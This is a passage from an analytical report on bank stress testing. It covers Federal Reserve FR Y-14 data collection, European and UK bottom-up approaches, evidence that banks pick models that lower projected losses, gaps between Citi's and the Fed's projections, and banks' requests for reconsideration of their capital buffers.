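It can also change a bank's capital requirement. The hypothetical bank in the earlier worked example had $400 billion of loans, $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a stress capital buffer at the 2.5 percent minimum. Its loans lost 3.6 percent. Suppose that $50 billion of them are commercial property loans with unusable data, and that the 90th percentile loss rate for such loans is 15 percent:

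| | Usable data | Unusable data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the $50 billion portfolio | $1.8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Bank's total loss before tax | $10.4 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Fall in the CET1 ratio | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The loans are the same in both columns, but with unusable data the bank needs another $2.5 billion of capital.

In the 2025 stress test, some of the data the Federal Reserve used were misleading. A bank that has agreed to sell a business may reclassify the business's loans as held for sale and its revenue as income from discontinued operations before the sale closes. The Fed uses different models for loans with different accounting labels, so the new label can change the projected loss. The Fed adjusted some of these inputs so that banks with similar risks were treated similarly. It expects to keep making such adjustments,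 so a bank's result can depend on staff decisions about its data as well as on the model.

### What the reporting costs

In May 2026 the Federal Reserve estimated that the 35 filers would spend 774,828 hours a year on FR Y-14. That averages about 22,000 hours per bank, or the work of roughly 11 full-time employees. A bank with a large trading business and every kind of loan presumably spends far more time on it.

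Banks have also had to file documents explaining their submissions. In October 2025, Federal Reserve staff proposed dropping some of these requirements, which the Fed expected to save each affected firm more than 10,000 pages on average. The proposal describes the documents as no longer needed to assess a submission, which gives the banks good grounds for complaining about them.

Yet the proposal would save the banks only an estimated 4,143 hours a year in total, or about 118 hours each, after counting the new fields it would add. That seems very little for so much paperwork, so either the new fields would take up most of the time saved or the estimates are rough.

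The industry's objections to new fields are mostly practical. In comments on changes that the Fed proposed in 2024, banks and their trade groups objected that:

- they needed about a year to change and test their systems, while the Fed had allowed about three months;
- loan fees vary too much for banks to report them consistently;
- their financial systems may not record breaches of loan terms;
- several definitions were too vague.

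After objections, the Fed dropped a field on how corporate loans are repaid over time and an extra year-end report on trading partners. It postponed most of the other changes until the end of 2026. It kept the fields on the fees banks charge, because the interest rate alone doesn't show what a bank earns for taking a risk.

Some of the industry's requests conflict. SIFMA and other groups want the models to account more closely for collateral and guarantors, which would require banks to fill in more fields.

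### What the 2025 and 2026 revisions changed

The changes adopted in May 2026 mostly concern corporate loans, and apply to data as of 31 December 2026. Banks will have to report more about:

- **Nonbank lenders:** the type and finances of borrowers that are themselves financial companies but don't take deposits, such as private credit funds. Special-purpose entities are exempt from the financial fields.
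- **Owners:** the largest financial sponsor behind a corporate borrower, such as a private equity firm, if it owns at least 25 percent.
- **Covenants:** whether the loan contract sets financial conditions, such as a limit on debt, and whether the borrower has broken them.
- **Collateral:** a market value for every secured corporate loan.

Covenant data may be the most useful of these for a loss model. The Federal Reserve notes that borrowers break covenants more often than they miss payments, and usually well before they default. A model that uses only missed payments would detect a borrower's trouble later.

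The November 2025 proposal would remove 18 fields on home equity loans, including the number of housing units and the property valuation method, along with borrowers' mailing addresses. It would add data on private equity holdings, agreements to share credit card profits and losses, and hedges, which are positions a bank takes to offset losses elsewhere. FR Y-14 captures hedges only in part, so the test can leave some out and overstate the bank's losses.

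Both revisions start from the same estimate of 761,839 reporting hours a year. If the Fed adopted both in full, the total would rise by about 8,800 hours, or just over 1 percent.

鲍 reports that the final rules of September 2026 largely match the 2025 proposals. On 2 October, the Federal Reserve (2026) posted a final notice on FR Y-14 and draft forms for another revision.

The slow pace of these changes is a bigger problem than the hours. In June 2024 the Fed proposed to collect more detail on nonbank lenders, and it hoped to have the first data that September. Banks will first report it for the end of 2026, more than two years later than the Fed had hoped. In the meantime the Fed can ask for data separately, as it has for synthetic securitisations, in which a bank pays investors to take on some of the losses from a pool of loans. Still, a regulator that waits for a new kind of lending to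 become large before designing a form for it may not have the data when it needs them.

### Other uses of the data

Because the Fed keeps the data from past tests, it can rerun those tests with a new model. For its 2025 proposal, it reran the 2024 and 2025 tests for 30 banks with the proposed models and a revised market shock. It found that the changes would have lowered buffer requirements by about 0.23 percentage points on average, of which 0.13 points came from the models and 0.10 from the market shock. For the US banks in Category I, the average reduction was 0.25 points. The Fed warns that these estimates depend heavily on the scenario and on each year's data, and two years is a small sample.

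The yearly reports also let the Fed compare its projections with the banks' own. It could defend its four-quarter rule for loan provisions with this comparison, although similar totals don't show that the two sets of projections agree for each bank.

Supervisors also use the reports outside the stress test, for example to see how much banks have lent to private credit funds and similar firms. One commenter asked the Federal Reserve to publish the new data on these loans to support financial stability. The Fed replied that FR Y-14 is confidential supervisory information and that it does not expect to disclose what banks report about individual borrowers. Outsiders building their own version of the test therefore have to rely mostly on banks' public accounts.

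### The bank still supplies the inputs

The Fed writes the equations, but most of the inputs come from the banks, and some of them are the banks' own judgments. The corporate loan model uses the bank's internal rating of the borrower, and the market shock calculation uses the bank's estimates of how its positions respond to price changes. The reported market value of collateral is also sometimes out of date, because a bank that doesn't regularly revalue collateral reports the value from when it made the loan.

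The Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal would increase this dependence in one respect, by relying more on the banks' own projections of net noninterest income, such as fees minus certain expenses. The change is meant to make revenue projections less sensitive to a recent good year. It may well improve them, but it is an odd choice for a test whose first principle is independence from the banks.

Because the Fed has data from 35 banks, it can check them against each other, which no single bank can do. If two banks lend to the same company and one rates it much more highly, supervisors can ask why. The comparison helps less when all the banks make the same mistake, such as valuing office buildings too generously.

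## Who should run the models: the regulator, the banks or both?

Stress tests differ in who turns the banks' data into projected losses and who has the last word on the result.

In a top-down test, such as the Fed's, the regulator runs the models. In a bottom-up test, the banks run them under the regulator's rules. The European Union's test is mostly bottom-up, and the Bank of England combines the two.

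### The European test

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, organises a stress test every two years. The latest, the *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025), covered 64 banks with about 75 percent of the EU's banking assets. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 15.8 to 12.1 percent in the test's three-year recession scenario.

The EBA describes its method as "constrained bottom-up". All the banks work from the same scenario, which has a separate path for each EU country's economy, and they project the results with their own models. Because a bank would usually prefer to report a small loss, the rules limit what it can assume. The EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), a draft rulebook of more than 200 pages for the next test, includes these limits for the recession scenario:

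| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Loans in default | They can't recover, and the bank can't release the reserves it holds against them |
| Net interest income | It can't rise above its 2026 level |
| Income from clients' trading | At most 80 percent of its average over the past three years |
| Administrative expenses | They can't fall below their 2026 level, apart from approved one-off items |
| Failing trading partners | Between two and five, depending on how risky the bank's portfolio is |
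| Tax | 30 percent for every bank |

The limits can matter as much as the models. In the 2025 test, the fall in markets cost the banks €187 billion in the first year, but income from clients' trading helped cut the three-year loss to €98 billion. Without a cap on that income, a bank could have offset much of its trading loss by assuming its clients would trade more.

The EBA has stopped using the banks' models for some items. It moved fee income to a central model in 2023. In 2025 it introduced binding formulas for net interest income, so banks now supply only the starting figures. The EBA explained that banks' projections had often been close to what the limits implied. Their modelling therefore added cost but little information. Banks still project the effect of their interest rate hedges, which differ a lot between banks.

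The draft for 2027 keeps both central projections. It also cuts the number of data points by 55 percent, mainly by reusing reports that banks already file, according to the EBA (2026).

Supervisors review what the banks submit, which they call quality assurance. They compare a bank's projections with those of other banks and with the output of their own "challenger" models, and may press the bank to change its figures. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro area banks, covered 96 banks in 2025, 51 in the EBA's test and 45 smaller ones in a parallel test. The published projections are still each bank's own, but its supervisor must confirm them first.

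The ECB uses the results to set "Pillar 2 guidance", the capital it expects a bank to hold on top of its binding requirements, and does not pass or fail banks. According to its *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), the ECB first places each bank in a bucket based on the largest projected fall in its CET1 ratio. Supervisors then choose a figure, normally within the bucket's range. This process leaves more room for judgment than the Fed's formula for the stress capital buffer. It also gives banks a reason to project small losses.

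### The Bank of England's mixed approach

The Bank of England asks the largest British banks to project their own results under its scenario. Its staff compare the projections across banks, run their own models and set the final figures. The approach resembles the 2009 US test, in which supervisors revised the banks' initial projections.

The Bank began these tests in 2014 and originally held them every year. In 2024 it decided to hold the full test every other year, starting in 2025, so the next is due in 2027. In between, it can run a desk-based test with its own models, as it did in 2024. This saves the banks most of the work, but they contribute no projections.

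| | Federal Reserve | EU-wide test | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose figures count | The Fed's | The bank's, after review | The Bank of England's |
| Independence | High, apart from the inputs | Depends on the limits and the review | Depends on how far staff depart from the banks' figures |
| Detail on a single bank | Limited to what the reporting forms capture | High | High |
| Comparability | High, because every bank faces the same equations | Weaker where banks use their own models | Depends on staff adjustments |
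| Main costs | Loan-level reporting and building the models | Modelling at every bank and checking the results | Both kinds of modelling, but every other year |
| Likely form of gaming | Moving into assets that the Fed's models treat mildly | Choosing models that project small losses | The same, unless staff correct it |

### The case for using the banks' models

A reporting form can't fully capture what a bank knows about its business. Its lawyers know how a lawsuit is going, and its traders know how their hedges fit together. The bank can also revalue every derivative at the scenario's prices, whereas the Fed works from the sensitivities that banks report. Sensitivities are good for estimating the effects of small price changes but can be misleading for large ones. The EBA requires a full revaluation from banks with larger trading businesses.

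A central model is also harder to build for Europe than for one country. It would have to cover borrowers under many legal systems, and how much a bank recovers on a defaulted mortgage depends heavily on how quickly the local courts let it sell the home.

Using many models also means that a mistake in one model doesn't distort every bank's capital requirement. And banks can plan more easily if they know how the result will be calculated. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) cites Covas's argument that letting banks use their own models to decide payouts to shareholders would reduce uncertainty and make more credit available.

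A bank that runs the test itself also has to gather data from all its subsidiaries, work out how its borrowers would fare in a recession and defend the answer to supervisors. A bank that receives a number from its regulator has less reason to do this work. The ECB scores banks on how well they handle the data requirements and how they respond during the test, and weaknesses can lead to a higher binding capital requirement.

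There is some evidence that banks' methods are improving. The ECB found that banks were better at modelling losses by industry in 2025 than in 2023, although they might have improved without the test.

It also found that many banks still used basic methods, such as applying general assumptions about the economy instead of modelling particular industries. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) adds that many banks still had deficient information systems. In its own report, the EBA compared banks' 2023 projections of losses from misconduct, such as fines, with what happened in 2023 and 2024. Banks tended to underestimate the losses in the second year, even though these projections were for the baseline scenario, with no recession. A bank's knowledge of its own business therefore doesn't guarantee that it will estimate its losses well.

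### Evidence that modelling choices lower losses

A bank can lower its projected losses through its choice of model, without falsifying anything. Suppose two models fit its past losses equally well, but one projects losses of 4 percent in the test's recession and the other 5 percent. On €200 billion of loans, the difference is €2 billion. If the bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is 2 percentage points of its CET1 ratio, before tax. A supervisor might find nothing wrong with either model, but the bank has a clear reason to choose the one with lower losses.

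Niepmann and Stebunovs, both economists at the Federal Reserve, looked for this behaviour in the European tests of 2014 and 2016. They couldn't see the banks' models, but the EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, scenario and year. They used these to estimate an approximate model for each of 50 banks, separately for the two tests:

log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

Here l is the projected loss rate, and F combines a country's GDP growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario, with weights estimated for each country. β measures how strongly the bank's losses respond to F, and α reflects whether the bank's losses are generally high or low. The equation was estimated separately for corporate and retail loans.

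They could then ask what a bank would have projected in 2016 with its 2014 model, and the reverse. The totals for the recession scenario, in billions of euros, were:

| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | 254 | 237 |
| 2016 models | 387 | 179 |

In both the 2014 and 2016 tests, the models used that year projected lower losses than the other year's models would have. Projected losses in the 2016 test would have been about a third higher with the 2014 models.

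The pattern across banks is more suspicious than the totals. Model changes lowered losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario. This held after controlling for changes in the riskiness of the banks' loans. The reductions were also larger for countries where a bank did more of its lending, which is where a lower loss rate helps it most.

After excluding the part explained by changes in risk, model changes reduced the average bank's losses by the equivalent of an estimated 1.7 percent of its CET1 capital. For the ten banks that gained most, the figure was 15 percent. For a bank with a CET1 ratio of 12 percent, these reductions are worth about 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. The average effect is small, but the effect for the ten banks is large enough to change a bank's capital guidance.

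Share prices give similar evidence, though for only 32 banks. The more a bank's model changes had lowered its projected losses, the more its shares rose in the two days after the 2016 results. The paper's explanation is that investors expected lower capital requirements and therefore higher dividends. If the banks' loans had become safer, the price of insuring their debt against default should have fallen. It didn't, but the statistical evidence on this point is weak.

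There are two reasons for caution. The published figures already include changes that supervisors asked for, so the authors can't tell which model changes were the banks' own idea. The method could also create part of the pattern, because the authors use their estimate of the 2014 model to calculate both the effect of the new scenario and the effect of the new model. If that estimate overstates what a bank would have lost in 2016, the new scenario will look harsher, and the model change more generous, than they really were. The authors got similar results when they measured model changes on the 2014 scenario and loans, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

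### How well the European tests predicted losses

Stress tests are hard to check because the hypothetical recession almost never happens. Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017), in *Back-testing European stress tests*, addressed this problem by using the published results of the 2014 test to estimate how each bank's losses respond to the economy. They then applied these estimates to the actual growth, inflation and unemployment figures for 2014 and 2015, and compared the predicted losses with the provisions that banks reported. Niepmann and Stebunovs later adapted this method.

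The predictions were fairly good, explaining 43 percent of the variation in how far banks' losses departed from their baseline projections in 2014 and 21 percent in 2015. Share prices also moved in the expected direction, falling by about 0.3 percent on average when economic news raised a bank's predicted losses by 1 percent of its CET1 capital.

The paper found no sign that large or government-owned banks had understated their losses, but banks from countries with weaker banking systems tended to lose more than predicted, relative to other banks. This bias was clearest for Italy and, to a lesser extent, Spain. Two of the paper's three authors worked for the French supervisor, so it is reassuring that they were willing to report it.

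This is good evidence that the 2014 test contained real information, but 2014 and 2015 were fairly mild years, with slightly higher growth and lower unemployment than in the baseline scenario. Stress tests are meant to show how banks would fare in a deep recession, and the backtest can't show whether the models would have been accurate in one.

A test that banks have gamed can still rank them correctly, even if it understates the losses of many of them. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the 2016 models tracked differences in banks' actual losses about as well as the 2014 ones, despite the adjustments. The ranking may be enough for an investor choosing between two banks, but a supervisor setting capital also needs the size of the losses to be right.

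### What the supervisors' review adds

If banks make their projections too optimistic, a good review by supervisors might correct them. One could measure the correction by comparing the capital ratio in a bank's first submission with the ratio in its final result. But the published projections for each bank are the final ones, so they don't show how much supervisors changed.

An older comparison gives some indirect evidence. Camara and colleagues also applied their backtest to the 2011 European test, which did much worse than the 2014 one. Its baseline projections were too optimistic, and the estimated models explained little of the gap between those projections and actual losses. National supervisors and the EBA checked the 2011 results. By 2014 the ECB was in charge of quality assurance, and it had also reviewed the banks' assets before the test began.

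That fits the idea that a strong central reviewer makes banks more honest in bottom-up tests. But by 2014 Europe had also created better ways to support a failing bank, which made it safer to report bad news, much as the Treasury's offer of capital had done in the US in 2009. The 2011 data were also less detailed, which alone would make the backtest less accurate.

The ECB evidently still finds some banks' submissions insufficiently prudent. In 2025 it tightened its review of such submissions and sent staff on short visits to selected banks during the test. Some banks also faced longer inspections afterwards.

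According to Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consulting firm, banks believe the ECB decides in advance how much capital each of them should lose and uses its quality assurance review to get that result. The firm adds that the test has so many constraints that banks learn nothing useful for managing their risks. This is an industry view, and a supervisor with a challenger model will have some expectation of the result. But if the complaint is even partly right, Europe is bearing the expense of a bottom-up test for results close to those of a top-down one.

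The strongest argument for bottom-up tests is that they improve risk management, which they can do even if the banks' figures don't determine their capital. In the US, for example, the results of company-run tests aren't used in the buffer formula. A bank may take such a test less seriously, but it also has less reason to choose a model that makes it look stronger.

For ordinary loans, where a regulator can compare thousands of similar borrowers across banks, the evidence favours having the regulator make the final estimate. The case for using banks' projections is stronger for complicated trading positions, hedges and lawsuits, where a single model for all banks would miss too much. The supervisor still needs some way to check those projections. The Fed's trading loss estimates are a compromise of this kind, since they rely partly on output from banks' internal models.

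## How far apart are the banks' projections and the Fed's?

For the June 2026 test, Citi projected that its CET1 ratio would fall by 1.4 percentage points in the Fed's recession scenario, while the Fed projected a fall of 2.9 points. Large US banks run the scenario through their own models and publish the results. Both sides use the same scenario and starting balance sheet, so most of the difference comes from the models. As a group, the largest banks usually look stronger in their own tests, but the gap varies a lot between years, and some banks project a worse result than the Fed does.

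### Comparing like with like

A projected capital ratio depends partly on what the bank pays its shareholders during the recession. In the 2010s, DFAST's standard assumptions were that banks kept dividends at their recent level and bought back no shares. The current assumptions, listed in Citi's *2026 Annual Stress Test Disclosure* (2026), rule out common dividends too. CCAR used each bank's planned payouts, so a gap between a bank's DFAST figure and a CCAR figure would reflect different payout assumptions as well as different models.

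The scenario and the legal entity must also match. Banks have run tests on scenarios they designed themselves, and those results don't belong in the comparison. Citi also publishes separate figures for its main banking subsidiary, whose CET1 ratio falls by only 0.7 points.

Balance sheet assumptions are harder to align because the banks and the Fed have often disagreed about them. The hypothetical bank in the earlier worked example had $48 billion of CET1 left at its low point and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9.6 percent. With the same losses, the ratio would be 10.1 percent if those assets had shrunk by 5 percent and 9.1 percent if they had grown by 5 percent.

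### From 2013 to 2017

The first three years of comparisons come from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York: Hirtle and Kovner (2014), in *Comparing Bank and Supervisory Stress Testing Projections*; Hirtle, Kovner and McKay (2014), in *Becoming More Alike?*; and Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), from the New York Fed's research blog. They added up projected net income over nine quarters for the same 18 banks:

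| Test | Fed's projection ($bn) | Banks' projection ($bn) | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | −194 | −96 | 98 |
| 2014 | −188 | −130 | 58 |
| 2015 | about −200 | about −160 | about 40 |

In 2013 the Fed projected lower revenue than the banks did and higher losses on every type of loan. The loss projections differed most for first mortgages and commercial property loans. The Fed expected losses on these to rise well above their recent level, while the banks expected little or no rise. Both portfolios had already lost a great deal in the financial crisis, so the banks may have thought that most of the bad loans were gone.

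By 2014 the Fed's revenue projection had risen above the banks', which left loan losses as the main source of the gap. The difference in loan losses grew by $20 billion that year, partly because the Fed replaced the banks' forecasts of loan growth with its own. In 2015 the projections moved closer for most consumer loans and further apart for business loans. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to timing, since the Fed mostly counts expected losses while some banks' models include losses only when the bank writes off the loan. This timing difference affects loan losses much more than net income.

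*Fed's versus banks' own models in stress testing* (Covas, 2017), written for The Clearing House, a bank trade group, appears to contradict the New York Fed's finding. Over five years of tests, the banks' projections of pre-tax income were on average more pessimistic than the Fed's, especially for revenue. Both findings could be right, because Covas covered a longer period and a few giant banks dominate the New York Fed's totals. Individual banks differed from the Fed in both directions. In one test, Wells Fargo projected a loss of $17.1 billion while the Fed projected a gain of $4.8 billion, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Federal Reserve much more optimistic than banks on stress-test income*. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley projected smaller losses than the Fed did.

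For a bank's capital requirement, the lowest CET1 ratio matters more than total income. Bassett and Berrospide (2018), in *The Impact of Post-Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending*, defined a "capital gap":

Capital gap = lowest CET1 ratio in the bank's test − lowest CET1 ratio in the Fed's test

In 2015, for example, Morgan Stanley's ratio fell from 15.2 percent to 8.6 percent in the bank's own test and to 6.3 percent in the Fed's, a gap of 2.3 points. Across the banks, the gap averaged about 0.7 points from 2015 to 2017 and had narrowed by 2017, though some banks projected lower ratios than the Fed did. Bassett and Berrospide, who both worked at the Fed, found no sign that a larger gap unduly restricted a bank's lending.

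The banks projected lower income than the Fed but still ended up with more capital, which Covas would attribute to the balance sheet. The Fed assumed that loans would grow during the recession, which raised risk-weighted assets, while the banks assumed that customers would borrow less. Much of the capital gap in those years may therefore have had little to do with losses.

### The gap since 2023

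The Fed has since dropped the growth assumption, yet the gap widened again. Risk.net, a financial news site, compared the Fed's projections with those of the eight US GSIBs and Northern Trust. *US banks' stress-test projections stray further from Fed's in 2023* reports that the average gap that year was more than double its level in the previous two tests. *US banks' stress test accuracy worsens in DFAST 2024* reports that the 2024 gap was the widest in at least six years. The word "accuracy" is misleading because the recession in the test didn't happen, so nobody knows whether the banks' projections or the Fed's were more accurate.

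In 2023, Citi projected a fall in its CET1 ratio that was 1.7 percentage points smaller than the Fed's projection, the largest such difference among the GSIBs, according to *Citi’s stress-test estimates out of sync with Fed’s*. Citi opened talks with the Fed to understand why their projections of noninterest income differed (Citi, 2023). Two years later, *Citi leads US banks in lowballing capital hit in stress test* found that Citi again had the widest gap, and that Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo also projected much stronger ratios than the Fed did.

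### Citi in 2026

The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's revenue and pre-tax income as a share of average assets, and Citi reports its own the same way. The Fed's lowest ratio and both loss figures below are calculated by subtraction.

| | Citi's models | Fed's models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting CET1 ratio | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 11.8% | about 10.3% |
| Fall, in points | 1.4 | 2.9 |
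| Revenue before losses, share of assets | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Losses, share of assets | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Pre-tax income, share of assets | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The 1.5-point gap equals about $18 billion of capital. Citi, which has about $2.6 trillion of assets, earns $13.2 billion before tax over the nine quarters in its own projection and roughly breaks even in the Fed's. Higher revenue in Citi's projection explains perhaps a third of that difference, and lower losses explain the rest. The balance sheet explains almost nothing this time, because Citi projects that its risk-weighted assets will shrink by less than 1 percent. The income difference equals only 1.1 points of CET1, so timing, taxes and other capital items must account for the rest of the gap at the low point.

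Citi's loss rates show where the disagreement over losses might lie. The second column is the Fed's average for all 32 banks, not its figure for Citi:

| Loan type | Citi's projection for itself | Fed's average for 32 banks |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Commercial and industrial | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Credit cards | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Other consumer loans | 21.7% | 7.3% |
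| All loans | 5.7% | 6.9% |

Corporate loans seem the most likely source of the difference in losses. If Citi's corporate loans lost 9.0 percent instead of 3.9 percent, the bank would lose nearly $8 billion more, which is most of the difference. But Citi's borrowers may well be safer than average, in which case the Fed's loss rate for them would be lower too.

Under the buffer formula, the Fed's 2.9 points would exceed the 2.5 percent minimum even without dividends. With Citi's own 1.4 points, the bank would need planned dividends of about $13 billion a year to exceed the minimum. Neither figure has any effect for now because the freeze keeps Citi's buffer at 3.6 percent until October 2027 (Citi, 2026). The bank warns in its disclosure that it may be unable to explain why its projections differ from the Fed's.

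### Why the projections differ

Optimism among the banks can't easily explain every difference, such as Wells Fargo's $17.1 billion loss or Covas's finding that banks were more pessimistic about revenue. European banks do appear to have adopted models that lowered their projected losses, and an American bank would also like to look strong, although its own result doesn't affect its buffer. But a bank may prefer to look cautious. One analyst told S&P Global Market Intelligence that he would rather see a bank project larger losses than the Fed.

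The Fed is conservative on purpose. For instance, it assumes that a bank recovers only 10 percent of what its failed trading partner owes. This can't be the whole explanation for the differences, because the banks' own projections are sometimes harsher than the Fed's. In 2025, Goldman projected $3.7 billion of trading and counterparty losses for itself, significantly more than the Fed did, according to *Softer DFAST market shock favours Goldman but confounds comparability*.

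The Fed's use of industry-wide relationships fits the pattern better. The Fed estimates each model on data from many banks, and two banks with the same portfolio get the same result, a principle that *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022) calls "equal treatment". Such a model may be right on average but will be too harsh on some banks and too lenient on others, probably the same ones each year. Covas found that the disagreements persist, although they were only partly predictable, and Citi's gap was large in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

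A bank's better knowledge of its own business would produce much the same pattern, so published totals can't separate these two explanations. Researchers could run a single made-up loan portfolio through every bank's models. Because the loans would be identical, any differences in the results couldn't come from the banks' knowledge of their own borrowers. Researchers could also compare the banks' and the Fed's projections with losses in a real recession, though that raises the problems of checking any stress test against actual events.

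My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it cleared the banks altogether.

### Do banks copy the Fed?

Until 2020, the Fed could reject a bank's capital plan if the bank fell short in the Fed's projections. This gave banks a reason to build models that reproduced the Fed's results. If every bank used similar models, the banks might all miss the same new risk.

Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed’s Stress Test Results?* (2015) tested for copying with data from 2013 to 2015. The first test asked which of the previous year's projections better predicted a bank's current one:

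Bank's projection(t) = a(t) + b × bank's projection(t−1) + c × Fed's projection(t−1)

Here a(t) captures whatever affected all banks in year t. Copying would make c large. For pre-tax income, revenue and loan losses, b was positive and statistically significant, while c was much smaller and insignificant.

The second test was whether banks whose projections were far from the Fed's one year moved closer the next. Projections of loan losses and pre-tax income showed no measurable movement towards the Fed's. When the Fed had projected a higher loss rate than a bank had, the bank lowered its own projection the following year almost half the time. Revenue projections did move towards the Fed's, but the previous year's gap explained little of the change.

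The second test is biased towards finding convergence. A bank whose revenue projection happened to be unusually low one year would tend to raise it the next, which would look like a move towards the Fed. The evidence of convergence in revenue is therefore weaker than it seems, and the lack of convergence in loan losses is more convincing. The widening gaps of 2023 and 2024 also count against steady convergence. The 2020 reform stopped the Fed from rejecting a bank's capital plan because the bank fell short in the Fed's projections. This may have weakened the incentive to copy the Fed, but nobody has shown that it caused the gaps to widen.

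### How a bank can ask for reconsideration

A bank that thinks the Fed's result is wrong can ask the Board to reconsider its stress capital buffer. The Fed normally sends the bank its preliminary buffer by 30 June. The bank then has 15 days to submit a detailed explanation and may request an informal hearing, which the Board can refuse. The Board generally answers within 30 days, and the final buffer takes effect on 1 October.

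Fed staff who don't build or run the models review the request. They look for errors in the result, including errors in how the bank's data were handled, and check whether each model operated as intended. The standard is narrow because a model can work as intended and still fit a particular bank poorly.

The Fed turned down the first eight banks that appealed, according to Banking Dive, a trade news site. It refused BMO, Capital One, Citizens, Goldman Sachs and Regions in the first year of the process (Federal Reserve, 2020), and Reg Report's *Fed stays course on large bank capital levels* (2022) reports that it also refused Bank of America and Huntington. The Fed did correct a mistake of its own in September 2020. It had miscalculated loss rates on certain public welfare investments, which overstated losses at five banks, and it revised the requirements for two of the five (Federal Reserve,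 2020).

### Goldman Sachs, 2024

Goldman was the first bank to have its buffer reduced on reconsideration. Its preliminary buffer was 6.4 percent, and its chief executive, David Solomon, complained that the increase didn't reflect changes in the bank's business (Goldman Sachs, 2024). The Federal Reserve cut the buffer to 6.2 percent in its *Response to request for reconsideration* (2024).

The Board accepted two of Goldman's four arguments, both about one-off expenses. Goldman had written down GreenSky, a lending business it was selling, and some investment entities on its books. The Fed's models had used these charges to project Goldman's expenses in the recession, as if the bank would keep incurring them. The Board adjusted the data without changing the models.

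The Board rejected Goldman's complaints that the revenue models put too much weight on recent performance and that total assets were a poor guide to expenses. But it told staff to explore improvements to these models. A year later, the Board proposed making revenue projections less sensitive to recent results, so Goldman had identified a real weakness, even though the Board said the model "functioned as intended". The Board also agreed to start giving each bank its projected CET1 ratio for all nine quarters. Banking Dive reports that the Fed later cut Goldman's buffer again, to 6.1 percent.

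### Morgan Stanley, 2025

Morgan Stanley made 14 arguments, four of them in a late supplement. In the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley’s preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025), the Board accepted two and lowered the buffer from 5.1 to 4.3 percent. These were the most informative exchanges:

| Morgan Stanley's argument | The Board's answer |
|---|---|
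| Losses on loans carried at market value were too large and came too early | Accepted: the model did not suit this unusual portfolio |
| A 10 percent recovery was too low for its largest trading partner | Kept the rate, but left out that partner and used the next largest |
| Financial advisers' pay falls automatically with revenue | Rejected: the model reflects many firms' past behaviour, and the Fed was already phasing in an adjustment |
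| Total assets are a poor guide to operational losses | Rejected: the relationship rests on a long record of industry losses |
| The test counted some trading losses twice | Rejected: some overlap is consistent with the purpose of the market shock |

On the first point, Morgan Stanley argued that the Fed's result implied a jump in credit spreads nearly ten times the largest in any past quarter. The Board lowered its assumptions about the loss on each default and how much borrowers would draw from unused credit lines. On the second, it decided that the trading partner, which it did not name, resembled the governments and international institutions that the model already excluded.

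Both decisions fit the view that industry-wide models can misjudge an unusual bank. The bank's rejected argument about advisers' pay may reflect something it knows that the model leaves out. But the change to the loan assumptions is hard to reconcile with the Fed's policy, restated in the same letter, of not adjusting projections for individual firms. The Fed changed the treatment of Morgan Stanley's portfolio for the 2025 test but did not adopt revised assumptions for all banks until 2026.

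The bank had plenty of capital with or without the cut. Its CET1 ratio was 15.0 percent, and its total CET1 requirement after the cut was 11.8 percent (Morgan Stanley, 2025).

The process has a built-in bias, because a bank has no reason to report an error that makes its buffer too small. Goldman, for example, had nothing to gain in 2025 from pointing out that its own trading loss estimate was higher than the Fed's. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* reports that Barr, who joined the unanimous vote for Morgan Stanley's reduction, wanted the Board to adjust requirements that are too low as well.

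## Why did the Fed reject capital plans of banks whose numbers passed?

In March 2014 the Fed projected that Citigroup's capital ratio would fall to 6.5 percent in a severe recession, still above the required 5 percent. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo all had lower projected ratios, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014), and the Fed accepted their capital plans. It rejected Citigroup's. (The ratio used tier 1 common capital, a forerunner of CET1.)

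In CCAR, examiners also looked at how each bank worked out its own capital needs. If that work was poor, the Fed could make a "qualitative objection" to the bank's plan, even if its projected capital ratio was high. The Fed wanted each bank to be able to find and measure the risks peculiar to it, because the Fed's own models do not capture them.

A bank's poor work can also distort the Fed's own projections. In March 2013 BB&T, a regional bank, announced that it had to correct its treatment of certain unused lending commitments, which raised its risk-weighted assets and lowered its capital ratios. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2013* (2013) notes that the Fed's projected ratio for the bank, 7.76 percent, still reflected the old figures. That month the Fed objected to BB&T's plan on qualitative grounds, perhaps partly because of this error.

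### What the examiners reviewed

A capital plan set out the dividends and share buybacks a bank wanted to make, together with its own stress test results. At least one of the stress scenarios had to be the bank's own, designed around its particular weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* (2018) lists six areas of review and gives an example of a past failing in each:

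| Area | What a bank needed | A past failing |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Managers who give the board of directors reliable analysis | Managers learned that lending standards had weakened but left the added risk out of the plan |
| Risk management | A full account of the bank's important risks | A bank identified its risks, then left some out of its scenarios and loss estimates |
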